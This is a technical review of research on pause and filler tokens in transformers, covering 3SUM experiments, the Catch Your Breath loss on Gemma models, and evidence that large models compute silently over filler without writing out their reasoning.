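Their other task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs of items add up to zero, which a transformer can normally work out without filler. To make it harder, the researchers shifted every digit by an offset and waited until the end of the list to reveal which of ten sets of offsets they had used. For example, offsets of 3 and 6 turn the digits 2 and 8 into 5 and 4. Under a causal mask, the positions holding 5 and 4 cannot attend to the token that reveals the offsets, so they cannot recover the original digits, but later positions can.

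The filler in this task was the shifted items repeated with dots between them. It added no information, but it was less uniform than a row of dots.

| 2SUM-Transform | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original numbers written out | 95.1 |
| Filler | 93.6 |
| Immediate answer | 78.7 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63 |

These are the best of five runs for each kind of data, because results varied a lot between runs. They show that training can find a good solution with filler, but not how reliably it does so.

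The task resembles answering a question at the end of a long document. Pauses weren't necessary for this in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, because two-way attention already let the words of a passage attend to the question after it.

### Which worked solutions help

The written sums were essential. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on problems with dots, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent from all three random starts, no better than when the model answered immediately.

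A bias from ordinary pretraining cannot explain this failure, because the network was not pretrained. A shortage of filler tokens is also unlikely to explain it. Each 14-item problem had 184 filler dots, so five passes through ten million problems would supply about 9 billion dots, half as many as the pauses in Goyal and colleagues' pause-pretraining.

The written sums probably helped by giving each position its own target. When a solution lists the pair sums in a fixed order, the loss at each position trains the network to compute one particular sum. That sum depends only on the original list, so the network can compute it the same way when dots replace the earlier sums. If the network is trained only on the final answer, it has to learn the whole method from one yes or no per problem. A list of 14 items has 91 pairs, and learning to add one of them correctly would improve the answer to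 very few problems.

Pfau and colleagues then replaced the pair sums with worked solutions whose steps depend on one another. For the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, such a solution goes as follows:

1. Add the first digits of A, B and C. The result is 0, so this triple is worth checking further.
2. Add their second digits. The result is 2, so the triple fails.
3. Add the first digits of B, C and D. The result is 0 again.
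4. Add their second digits. The result is also 0, so the answer is yes.

The second digits matter only if the first digits add up to zero, so the content of each step depends on earlier results. When dots replace the text, the network can't read those results back in. After training on a mixture of these solutions and filler, eight of nine runs were no more accurate than an immediate answer, even with ten passes through the data instead of five. The ninth run, on ten-item lists, scored above 95 percent, but it still reached 93.0 percent with a tenth of its dots, so most of the dots added little.

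Most written reasoning consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. In GSM8K solutions, for instance, each line usually builds on the one before. If a language model needs demonstrations of independent steps to learn to use filler, fine-tuning on solutions like these would not teach it to do so.

But the requirement can't apply to all training. Pause-pretraining used ordinary web text, which contains very little resembling a list of pair sums, and afterwards pauses raised the SQuAD score by 17.5 points. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, several recent large models also benefit from filler without any training designed for it. Models may learn to use pauses more easily from web text than from 3SUM because a pause that makes the next word slightly more predictable lowers the loss immediately. In 3SUM, the extra computation is useful only when most of its parts are in place.

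Another way to help training start is to begin with easier problems. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a one-layer transformer to compute parity from the answers alone. They made the problems harder in stages and added one extra position at each stage. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent throughout. It fell steadily when they used the same stages without extra positions, and it never rose above chance when they used neither.

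Gatmiry and colleagues filled the extra positions by feeding the network's own earlier output vectors back in as input. This added depth, which pauses don't, so their result may not carry over to pauses. It does show that a network can learn to use extra positions without labels for the intermediate steps.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, also fed output vectors back in, but they started from GPT-2, which had ordinary pretraining. They first fine-tuned it on full written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with fed-back vectors, one step at a time. They excluded the outputs at the new positions from the loss. On logic puzzles that require finding a path through stated relationships, accuracy rose as the model used more of these vectors and exceeded the accuracy of written reasoning.

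Ordinary pretraining therefore didn't prevent GPT-2 from learning to use extra positions in fine-tuning. The bias towards quick computation may still apply to pauses, because attending to the same empty token every time is less obviously useful to a network than attending to its own output fed back as input.

### What the dots contained

High accuracy with filler dots doesn't by itself show that the model used them in its computation. To check, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on 14-item lists and froze everything except the final attention layer. They retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots, separately for each number of dots. Accuracy rose steadily as dots were added and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of the original number.

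That pattern fits the pair-sum method. A list of n items has roughly n²/2 pairs, and the model had roughly n² dots, so about half of the dots should be enough.

The retrained layer might have solved part of the problem itself, so the researchers repeated the procedure on ten-item lists with one digit per item, which the network can solve without filler. On these lists, the probe reached 100 percent with 2 percent of the dots, the smallest share they tried, so the dots helped only on the harder problems. This is good evidence that the frozen layers had stored something useful at the dots, though it doesn't show what each dot contained.

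Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to read the contents of the filler positions directly. He trained a model of the same size on 3SUM and used the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden vectors into token probabilities. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the written solution. By the last layer, the filler token was the most likely, and a number from the solution was often second.

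Bharadwaj concludes that the model works through the solution and then overwrites it with filler. But half of the training examples had written solutions where the others had filler, so the numbers in the hidden vectors could be left over from learning to write solutions. His lists also had only seven items, close to the length at which Pfau and colleagues found filler unnecessary. The steps in his worked solutions depended on earlier steps, and Pfau and colleagues' models did not learn to use dots from solutions of that kind. To show that the numbers affected the answer, he would have had to change the hidden vectors and see whether the answer changed.

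### Does the shared embedding get in the way?

Vennam and colleagues compared thinking tokens with written reasoning by training a GPT-2-style network to multiply whole numbers and fine-tuning an ordinary Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and OpenBookQA. The four conditions were immediate answers, thinking tokens, written reasoning, and the last two combined.

| Accuracy (%) | 2-digit multiplication | 3-digit multiplication | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
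|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 37.2 |
| Thinking tokens | 7.3 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 37.2 |
| Written reasoning | 91.9 | 66.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Both | 92.3 | 67.8 | 17.5 | 39.6 |

The Llama results agree with the 2023 finding that adding such tokens only during fine-tuning helps little. Accuracy fell on GSM8K and didn't change on OpenBookQA. Thinking tokens helped on two-digit multiplication, though the score remained very low. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

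To explain these scores, Vennam and colleagues tracked the thinking token's embedding during training. It hardly moved from its starting value, and its cumulative gradient, the sum of all its gradients, was the smallest of the tokens they monitored. They argue that noisy gradients would cause this, because gradients in random directions almost cancel out. When they used two thinking tokens with different embeddings, both received large cumulative gradients and moved well away from their starting values. They say this verifies their hypothesis.

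A small cumulative gradient doesn't show that large gradients cancelled out, as the hypothesis requires. Every gradient could instead have been small because the network wasn't using the token. Comparing the average size of the individual gradients with the size of their sum would distinguish these two explanations. Vennam and colleagues propose a related measure, how much the gradient's direction varies, but report no values for it.

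They also report no accuracy for the model with two thinking tokens, so it is unclear whether the change in the embeddings improved its answers. An embedding can also be useful without moving far, because even a random vector lets the network recognise the token, and the rest of the network can learn what to compute at its position. Kim and colleagues later found that inserting pauses also changes the gradients at neighbouring real tokens, which tracking the pause embedding alone would miss.

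The strongest evidence against this explanation is that models have succeeded with a shared embedding. Goyal and colleagues used one embedding for every pause and gained 19.5 points on SQuAD. Pfau and colleagues used the same symbol for every dot in their 3SUM experiments, and accuracy reached 100 percent. A shared embedding may slow learning, especially in a short fine-tuning run, but it doesn't prevent a network from using extra positions. Goyal and colleagues left training with several different pause tokens as an open question, and only a comparison of accuracy with one embedding and with several can show how much sharing lowers accuracy.

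### Path-finding without pause-pretraining

Pauses have also helped a network that was not pretrained with them and was not trained to imitate worked solutions at the pause positions. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used pauses in a study of how transformers store facts, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Nagarajan and Kumar worked on both this study and the 2023 pause paper.

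The task uses a graph in which thousands of separate paths start from one root. A tiny version might have two paths from the root R, R–A–B–C and R–D–E–F. The network learns individual connections, such as A–B and B–C, in both directions. It also learns to write out the path from the root when given the end node. For C, the correct output is R, A, B, C. The researchers test it on end nodes whose full paths it has never seen.

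The difficult step is choosing between A and D right after R. Working backwards, the network would have to go from C to B and from B to A before writing either A or B. In the real experiments, the network had to choose among 5,000 or 10,000 paths of length 5 to 10.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on a mix of single connections and complete paths. They added up to ten pauses after the end node, in training and at inference, with no targets at the pause positions. For the same amount of training, a short run of pauses consistently raised the share of completely correct paths, and more pauses sped up learning further. They plot the effect as curves but don't report its size in numbers.

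The benefit was therefore faster learning, and the paper doesn't claim that the task requires pauses. Its main finding suggests why the task might not need them. The network learned similar embeddings for nodes on the same path, so it could choose A by finding the neighbour of R whose embedding was closest to C's. This takes a single comparison, however long the path is.

This result shows that a network can learn to benefit from pauses using ordinary task targets alone. Several differences could explain why it succeeded where fine-tuning in 2023 mostly failed:

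- The network had pauses in its path-finding examples from the start of training, and it had no earlier pretraining without them.
- It trained for thousands of passes through its data, with accuracy improving after about two thousand. The 2023 model saw each SQuAD question a little more than twenty times.
- Its prompt was a single node, so ten pauses raised the number of positions before the answer from one to eleven. After a 100-token prompt, ten pauses add only a tenth.
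- It could make progress on the task without pauses, which the 3SUM model could not do on long lists.

The last difference may explain why the path-finding network succeeded and the 3SUM network trained only on dots failed, since both started from random weights. But it can't explain the 2023 result, because the ordinary model could also make progress on its tasks without pauses. Prompt length is not a convincing explanation either, because pauses in fine-tuning alone barely helped on Natural Questions and lowered the score on WebQuestions, and both also have short prompts.

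That leaves the earlier pretraining and the amount of training as the likelier causes, and the path-finding experiment changed both at once. Researchers could separate them by first training a network on the graph without pauses, then adding pauses as they continue training it on paths. If the pauses no longer sped up learning, the earlier training would be the cause, as Goyal and colleagues conjectured. If the pauses helped only after many more passes, the amount of training would matter more.

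Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried teaching the connections first and the paths afterwards, though for a different purpose. Accuracy peaked briefly and then fell, apparently because fine-tuning disrupted what the network had memorised. A useful test would have to prevent this, for instance by keeping some single connections in the later training data.

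## Pauses after every token in pretraining and fine-tuning

In 2023, models pretrained without pauses were trained with them only in fairly short fine-tuning runs on single tasks. Galashov and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained such models with pauses far more extensively. They continued training two of Google's open Gemma models on C4, the web text that Goyal and colleagues had used for pretraining, with one, two or three pauses after every real token. Perplexity fell in both models, even with the ordinary pause loss, which counts only the prediction at the last pause. It fell further with a new loss, Catch Your Breath (CYB), which lets the model output "don't know" to take another step.

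The ordinary-loss result matters most here because it seems to contradict the finding that a model must be pretrained with pauses to benefit from them. Vaishnavh Nagarajan is an author of both papers.

### How the pauses enter the text

With three pauses per token, the phrase "lost his mind" becomes "lost", pause 1, pause 2, pause 3, "his", pause 1, pause 2, pause 3, "mind". A sequence of 2,048 real tokens grows to 8,192 positions. The pauses also follow every token at inference, including tokens the model generates. Attention stays causal throughout, whereas the 2023 fine-tuning let prompt tokens attend in both directions.

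Galashov and colleagues made two changes to help models that had never seen a pause. First, they gave all pauses in a run the same position number as the real token before them. Their models use rotary position embeddings, which make attention between two tokens depend on the difference between their position numbers. If each pause had its own number, neighbouring real tokens would be four apart instead of one, and a pretrained model would have to adjust to the new distances. In the 2023 work, pauses were numbered like any other token.

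The second change is to use a separate pause token for each place in the run, because the pauses share a position number. Two pauses with the same embedding and position number would enter the network as identical vectors.

### A loss that includes "don't know"

For each real token, the model has up to M steps in which to predict the next one. Step 1 is the real token's own position and the other steps are the pauses after it. At step i, the model gives "don't know" a probability dᵢ. If it answers instead, it gives the correct next token a probability tᵢ. To answer at step i, it has to decline at every earlier step, so the probability of answering there is

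sᵢ = d₁ × d₂ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ).

At the last step the model must answer, so the "don't know" probability there is set to 0. The CYB loss is

loss = −log(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + s_M t_M).

The sum in brackets is the model's overall probability of giving the correct token. The ordinary pause loss is just −log t_M.

Suppose one pause follows "his" and the correct next token is "mind". At "his", the model gives "mind" a probability of 0.3 and "don't know" a probability of 0.8. At the pause, it gives "mind" 0.6. The overall probability of "mind" is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the CYB loss is −ln 0.54 = 0.62. The ordinary loss is lower, at −ln 0.6 = 0.51, because it leaves out the weaker prediction at "his". Training can reduce the CYB loss by making "don't know" more likely. If its probability rose to 0.9, the overall probability of "mind" would rise to 0.57.

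For another token, the pause might make the prediction worse. If the probability of the correct token is 0.7 at the first step and 0.5 at the pause, and the model outputs "don't know" with probability 0.1, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. This gives a CYB loss of 0.39, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.69. Training would then lower the probability of "don't know".

The sum in the CYB loss is a weighted average of the predictions at the different steps, so it cannot exceed the best of them. For a fixed set of predictions, CYB can therefore beat the ordinary loss only on tokens where some earlier step did better than the last pause. But the ordinary loss trains only the output at the last pause, while CYB trains the output at every step in proportion to the probability of answering there.

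A pretrained model would almost never produce an unused token such as "don't know", so it might never learn during training that the token is useful. Galashov and colleagues shifted the output scores so that a model that otherwise scored all tokens equally would initially output "don't know" 90 percent of the time. Training worked better when this starting probability was at least 90 percent.

The full loss has two more settings. One discounts correct answers that come later, and the other forces the model to answer at a random step. Both raised perplexity in fine-tuning tests on the smaller Gemma model, even when the discount was only 1 percent per step. The main experiments use neither, so training does not penalize the model for waiting.

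The model still sometimes answers before the last pause, and its readout times vary with the token and the context. An earlier version of the paper shows a long delay after the word "silent", short delays after apostrophes, and no slowdown within a string of digits. "Don't know" also tends to be more likely when the next step will bring an improvement, but the link is loose, with rank correlations of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 at the first three steps, where 1 would be a perfect match.

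This choice saves no computation in the experiments, because the network processes all the pauses and "don't know" only determines which output to use. Galashov and colleagues also describe a version that would insert a variable number of pauses, but they leave it to future work.

### Results for models pretrained without pauses

The two models were Gemma3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, and the older Gemma1-2B, with about 2 billion. The next table gives their perplexity on held-out C4 text. The row with four times the data shows a baseline without pauses that used sequences of 8,192 real tokens. This baseline processed as many positions as the models with three pauses, so it used roughly the same amount of computation.

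| Further training on C4 | Gemma3-4B | Gemma1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.765 | 13.018 |
| No pauses | 10.670 | 12.173 |
| No pauses, four times the data | 10.694 | 11.953 |
| Ordinary loss, 1 pause | 10.512 | 12.098 |
| Ordinary loss, 2 pauses | 10.422 | 12.024 |
| Ordinary loss, 3 pauses | 10.359 | 11.983 |
| CYB, 1 pause | 10.351 | 11.865 |
| CYB, 2 pauses | 10.210 | 11.758 |
| CYB, 3 pauses | 10.131 | 11.657 |

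With the ordinary loss, each added pause lowered perplexity in both models. Three pauses lowered it modestly, by 2.9 percent in Gemma3-4B and 1.6 percent in Gemma1-2B, compared with the same training without pauses. In Gemma3-4B, this raised the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 9.4 to 9.7 percent, and with CYB it reached 9.9 percent. Training that model on C4 without pauses had already lowered its perplexity more than three times as much as adding pauses with the ordinary loss did.

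CYB did better than the ordinary loss at every number of pauses, and one pause with CYB did slightly better than three with the ordinary loss. The tables give one figure per model and no spread between training runs, so the 0.008 difference between those two results for Gemma3-4B means little. The larger differences are consistent across both models.

With the ordinary loss, training with three pauses did not consistently beat the baseline with four times the data. On Gemma1-2B, the baseline reached 11.953, slightly better than ordinary training with three pauses, so anyone with that much computation and enough text would have done as well without pauses. On Gemma3-4B, the extra data brought no improvement, and ordinary training with pauses did clearly better. CYB beat this baseline on both models with just one pause, which takes half as many positions.

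Oddly, Gemma3-4B gained nothing from training on four times as much text from the same source as the test data. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Galashov and colleagues chose one rate for all methods after trying several on Gemma1-2B, and they don't list any trials with the larger model or the longer sequences. The held-out texts also average only about 370 tokens, so training on long sequences couldn't help in the test. A better-tuned baseline might have come closer to the pause models.

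Lower perplexity on web text doesn't guarantee better answers, but pauses also raised Gemma3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 47.6 percent to 53.2 with the ordinary loss and 53.9 with CYB. If the test used all 1,319 problems in the standard set, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance variation in the questions. That variation alone is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point gain from ordinary pauses, but it could easily explain the further 0.7 points from CYB, which amount to about nine problems.

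GSM8K was also one of the tasks where pauses lowered accuracy in 2023 when they appeared only in fine-tuning. But the new result has no baseline with equal computation. More C4 text probably wouldn't have taught Gemma3-4B mathematics, since four times as much didn't even lower its perplexity on C4, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The evaluation also included HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, again without an equal-computation baseline. Galashov and colleagues conclude that CYB improves downstream performance as well as perplexity. HellaSwag adds little support for that, because the model without pauses scored no better than chance, 25 percent with four options. Models of this size normally do much better, so the low score is probably due to how the test was set up. A gain over that score could mean the model had merely learned to handle the question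 format.

### Why CYB does better than the ordinary loss

Galashov and colleagues designed CYB for models that can't predict how many pauses will follow a token, but in their own experiments every token has the same number of pauses after it and each pause has its own embedding. A model trained with the ordinary loss can therefore learn that the third pause is always the last, so the advantage of CYB must come from something else.

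It may come from the extra training signal. The ordinary loss trains the earlier steps only through their effect on later positions, while CYB also trains them to predict the next token directly. The model can also use an early prediction when more computation would make the prediction worse.

Averaging could also explain part of the gain. The CYB score combines up to four predictions for each token, and an average of several predictions often does better than any single one, even if the extra steps compute nothing special. Training a model with fixed weights for the four steps would test this. The closest test in the paper is a variant whose stopping times hardly varied from token to token, and it performed poorly. This suggests adjusting to each token matters, although the variant was also trained with a different loss.

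These questions affect how much credit CYB deserves. They don't affect the ordinary-loss result, where a single prediction from the last pause counts.

### The conflict with the 2023 result

Galashov and colleagues call it curious that the ordinary loss helped their pretrained models when Goyal and colleagues had seen no improvement from pauses added in fine-tuning. This overstates the conflict a little, since the earlier experiment did find small gains on about five of nine tasks. They suggest three changes that might explain the difference:

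- Each pause in a run has its own identity.
- All pauses in a run share one position number.
- Pauses follow every real token, where the earlier ones were random and infrequent.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices change one of these at a time. Separate identities can't matter when only one pause follows each token, because there is no other pause in the run to distinguish it from. A single pause still lowered perplexity by 0.158 in Gemma3-4B, half of the gain from three, and by 0.075 in Gemma1-2B, about two fifths of the gain from three. Separate identities are therefore not necessary for pauses to help a model pretrained without them, though they may be needed for the second and third pauses to add anything.

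The shared position number is still a plausible cause, but it was probably less important in 2023. The pauses then formed one block after the prompt, which moved the answer 10 or 50 positions further from the question but didn't change the distances between words within either one. Without a shared number, pauses after every token would increase every distance in the text. Sharing may therefore be essential to the new layout without explaining why the old one had so little effect.

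The third explanation fails because the 2023 pauses were random only in pretraining, so randomness can't explain why fine-tuning alone helped so little. The new layout lets pauses directly assist every prediction, whereas in the older one only the first answer token came straight after a pause. On GSM8K, where the model may write many tokens before it reaches the final number, this gives it extra positions at each point in the solution.

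Galashov and colleagues don't list the amount of training among their explanations, yet here the two experiments differ enormously. Their fine-tuning set has 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 real tokens, packed so that the sequences are full:

6,400,000 × 2,048 ≈ 13.1 billion real tokens.

With three pauses after each real token, the model also processes about 39 billion pause tokens. That is more than twice the roughly 18 billion in the 2023 pause-pretraining and about 300 times the 128 million in the longest of the earlier fine-tuning runs, on SQuAD with 50 pauses. The difference from the SQuAD run is even larger when measured in prediction targets. The model predicts each of the 13.1 billion real tokens from a pause, while the SQuAD run had 2.56 million answers, counting repeats. If those answers averaged five tokens, they would provide about 13 million targets, or a thousandth as many.

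Training on 13 billion tokens of general web text is closer to continued pretraining than to fine-tuning on a task. By the 2023 comparison's definitions, these Gemma models had ordinary pretraining followed by a short stage of pause-pretraining. Their improvement shows that a model can learn to use pauses after it has finished ordinary pretraining, but it doesn't refute the claim that task fine-tuning alone is usually not enough.

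Langford and colleagues found support for this view when they trained their model on 100 billion tokens and switched on its extra prediction step at different points in the run. This step works like a pause that no later token can attend to. Starting it after 42.5 billion tokens of standard training gave 94 percent of the improvement from using it throughout, and starting it after 75 billion gave 71 percent. Most of the benefit appeared within about 15 billion tokens after the switch, close to the 13.1 billion in the Gemma experiments.

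Langford and colleagues found that models that switched late to using the extra step had a loss 0.005 to 0.009 lower than a standard model given the same number of arithmetic operations, although a model that used the extra step from the beginning had done slightly worse than the standard one. Long training without the extra step therefore did not stop the network from learning to use it. Pauses that stay in the text may take longer to learn. Later tokens can't attend to the extra step, so the network has to learn only to predict from it, and not to store anything there for later.

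Too little training with pauses therefore seems to explain the 2023 failures better than a lasting bias from ordinary pretraining. To test this, researchers could train Gemma with the new layout on a few million answer tokens instead of 13 billion tokens of text, or continue training the 2023 model on general text with pauses before fine-tuning it. They would still need to account for other differences, since the Gemma models are larger, had much more pretraining, and were evaluated mostly by perplexity on the kind of text they had just been trained on, which is easier to improve than accuracy on a new task.

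### Pauses after every token from the start

Galashov and colleagues also trained the Gemma1-2B design from random weights on C4, using 56 times as many sequences as in fine-tuning, or about 730 billion real tokens. Perplexity was 12.893 without pauses, 12.500 with three pauses and the ordinary loss, and 12.054 with three pauses and CYB.

| Reduction in perplexity from three pauses | Ordinary loss | CYB |
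|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, pauses added later | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemma1-2B, pauses added later | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma1-2B, pauses from the start | 3.0% | 6.5% |

For the 2-billion-parameter design, ordinary pauses helped about twice as much when they were present from the start of training. This fits the 2023 finding that pause-pretraining makes pauses more useful, but the model trained from scratch also had 56 times as much training with them. Gemma3-4B gained almost as much from ordinary pauses, even though its original pretraining included none.

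The from-scratch comparison has no baseline with equal computation. The models with pauses processed four times as many positions as the one without, and using that extra computation for more text or a larger network might have produced some or all of the 3 percent gain. In the Gemma1-2B fine-tuning experiment, more text narrowly beat ordinary pauses, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

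Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence with stronger baselines in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They inserted one learned token after every real token, gave it the same position number as the real token, and computed the loss only at the inserted tokens. The version that keeps all the inserted tokens in the context is almost the same as using one pause per token with the ordinary loss.

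That version had a lower validation loss than the standard model at every size, by 0.030 to 0.047, and its average accuracy on five tasks was 1.0 to 2.4 points higher. The largest reduction in loss corresponds to a 4.6 percent drop in perplexity, which is more than Galashov and colleagues found with three pauses. However, their from-scratch run was far longer, and the difference might shrink as training goes on.

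Monea and colleagues got even better results when they let later tokens attend to an inserted token only while it was among the 64 most recent. The loss fell by 0.042 to 0.068 and accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.1 points. They argue that predicting the next token and storing information for later ones interfere when one vector does both, and that an inserted token separates the two. The result suggests that pauses don't work mainly by adding long-term storage, because hiding them from distant tokens should then have made the model worse.

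This explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of CYB, which again makes the prediction at the real token's position whenever the model answers at the first step. Perhaps the more direct training signal outweighs any interference. The two sets of experiments use different data, model sizes and lengths of training, so comparing their results can't show which effect is larger.

The version with limited attention also compared well with a standard model trained for longer. At the largest size, the standard model needed 47 billion tokens to match what this version had reached after 18 billion. This is 2.6 times as many tokens, while the inserted tokens only about double the computation per real token. Monea and colleagues do not report this comparison for the version that resembles ordinary pauses, which takes about 2.5 times the computation of a standard model on a full 4,096-token input.

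When Monea and colleagues kept one inserted token per real token in the context, peak memory rose by 75 to 81 percent. Text generation slowed by 7 percent in the three smaller models and by 17 and 36 percent in the two larger ones. With three pauses per token, the stored keys and values would be four times as large. These results qualify a claim in the Gemma paper, where Galashov and colleagues describe the extra computation from pauses at inference as trivial. They consider the main drawback to be the clutter that pauses add to the context.

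## Large models that use filler tokens without pause training

Pauses lowered the Gemma models' perplexity after about 13 billion tokens of further training with pauses. Since late 2025, researchers have reported that several much larger models answer some questions better after filler tokens, even though, as far as is publicly known, these models were not trained with pauses. Greenblatt reported this for mathematics problems in 2025, and later work extended the finding to questions that require chaining facts together and to models whose hidden vectors outsiders can inspect.

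In these experiments, the prompt contains several solved examples, usually with filler between each question and its answer, followed by a new question and more filler. The model then has to answer at once, without written reasoning. The researchers compare its accuracy with the same model's accuracy when the prompt has no filler.

### Gains on facts and arithmetic

In a two-hop question, the model needs one fact to find another. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, it has to recall the age, 86, and then the element, radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested two-hop and three-hop questions with the numbers 1 to 300 as filler. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from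 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions and from 5 to 7 percent on three-hop questions. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5 percent of the time, so Opus 4's three-hop scores are not far above guessing. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

Users cannot switch off the Gemini model's reasoning, so hidden reasoning may have inflated its scores. To reduce this risk, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and limited the output to 20 tokens. He estimates a slightly less than 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

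In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and 1,000 expressions with five to seven nested operations. Their filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens long. The table shows the ten models they could reliably stop from reasoning in words.

| Accuracy (%), without → with filler | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
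|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
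| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |

Most of these scores have a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so many of the small differences could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gains of about 10 points are too large to be. On nested arithmetic, only the Claude and Gemini models clearly improved, while several open models improved only on multiplication.

The largest gain in the paper, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is misleading. When the model had to write the counting filler itself, it also wrote out reasoning in about 90 percent of its outputs. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems were probably the easier ones. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4 under the same procedure, compared with 57.0 when the researchers prevented it from reasoning.

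Opus 4.5 also improved when the filler was the word "pause" repeated. Its multiplication score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 with the filler after the question, but only to 73.4 with the filler before it. Telling the model about the filler in its instructions made no difference.

The benefit depends heavily on the task, which may be why *Think Fast* found practically none when it combined its benchmarks.

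### Two open models

*Reading Between the Dots* concentrates on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models with published weights. It uses four tasks in which the model has to find an unstated value before it can answer:

- adding a number to a fact, such as 62 to the atomic number of silicon
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- giving one letter of an unstated name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
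- solving a short system of equations.

In an example of the last task, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21, and the model has to find 2 × *cad* − 29. It has to compute 100, then 79, then 158, and finally 129.

| Accuracy (%), without → with filler | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
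| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 (easier version) |

The researchers tried several lengths and kinds of filler, and some of these figures are for the best-performing one, which slightly favours filler. That can't explain the gains on equations, which were statistically significant at every length. The three-point gain on two-fact questions is less impressive. Counting filler corrected 135 of 1,500 answers there, but the small net gain means it also turned dozens of correct answers into wrong ones.

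As filler, dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well when the task was to add a number to a numerical fact, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. Qwen 3 480B, another open model, benefited less. Its score rose from 43 to 47 percent on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Filler could raise accuracy even if the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3 to 60.9 when the prompt contained no solved examples. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, the score was still 60.7. Those positions had no information about the two numbers, so the model could not have used them to multiply. The filler may instead have changed how the model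 distributed its attention, or shifted the position of the answer.

*Reading Between the Dots* provides evidence that information about the question may reach the answer through the filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8 percent of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, it gave 3 or 4 percent to the question and between 13 and 18 percent to the filler positions, which in turn attended to the question.

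The researchers used the logit lens to find out what the filler positions contained, as Bharadwaj had with a small model. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts with ten dots as filler, the first number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was not. The sum was among the two strongest number tokens for 21.7 percent of correct answers and 2.0 percent of wrong ones.

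In the equations task, the successive values appeared in the same order across layers with or without dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. This fits the rule that extra positions add width but not depth.

Greenblatt's multi-hop gains may still fit that rule, even though the second lookup has to wait for the first. Both lookups can happen within one pass through the layers, and extra positions might make each more reliable. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, possibly because four lookups don't fit in one pass. But lack of depth is probably not the whole reason, because Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could follow four hops more than 75 percent of the time when the prompt listed the possible facts and repeated them.

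### Swapping the contents of the dots

A value can be present in a hidden vector without affecting the answer, so the researchers swapped what the model had stored at the filler positions between prompts. The 2023 pause experiments lacked this control. For example, one prompt might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and another for the atomic number of oxygen plus 62, which is 70. After the model processes both, the researchers replace the keys and values at the first prompt's dots with those from the second, leave the rest of the first prompt unchanged, and check whether 70 becomes a more likely answer.

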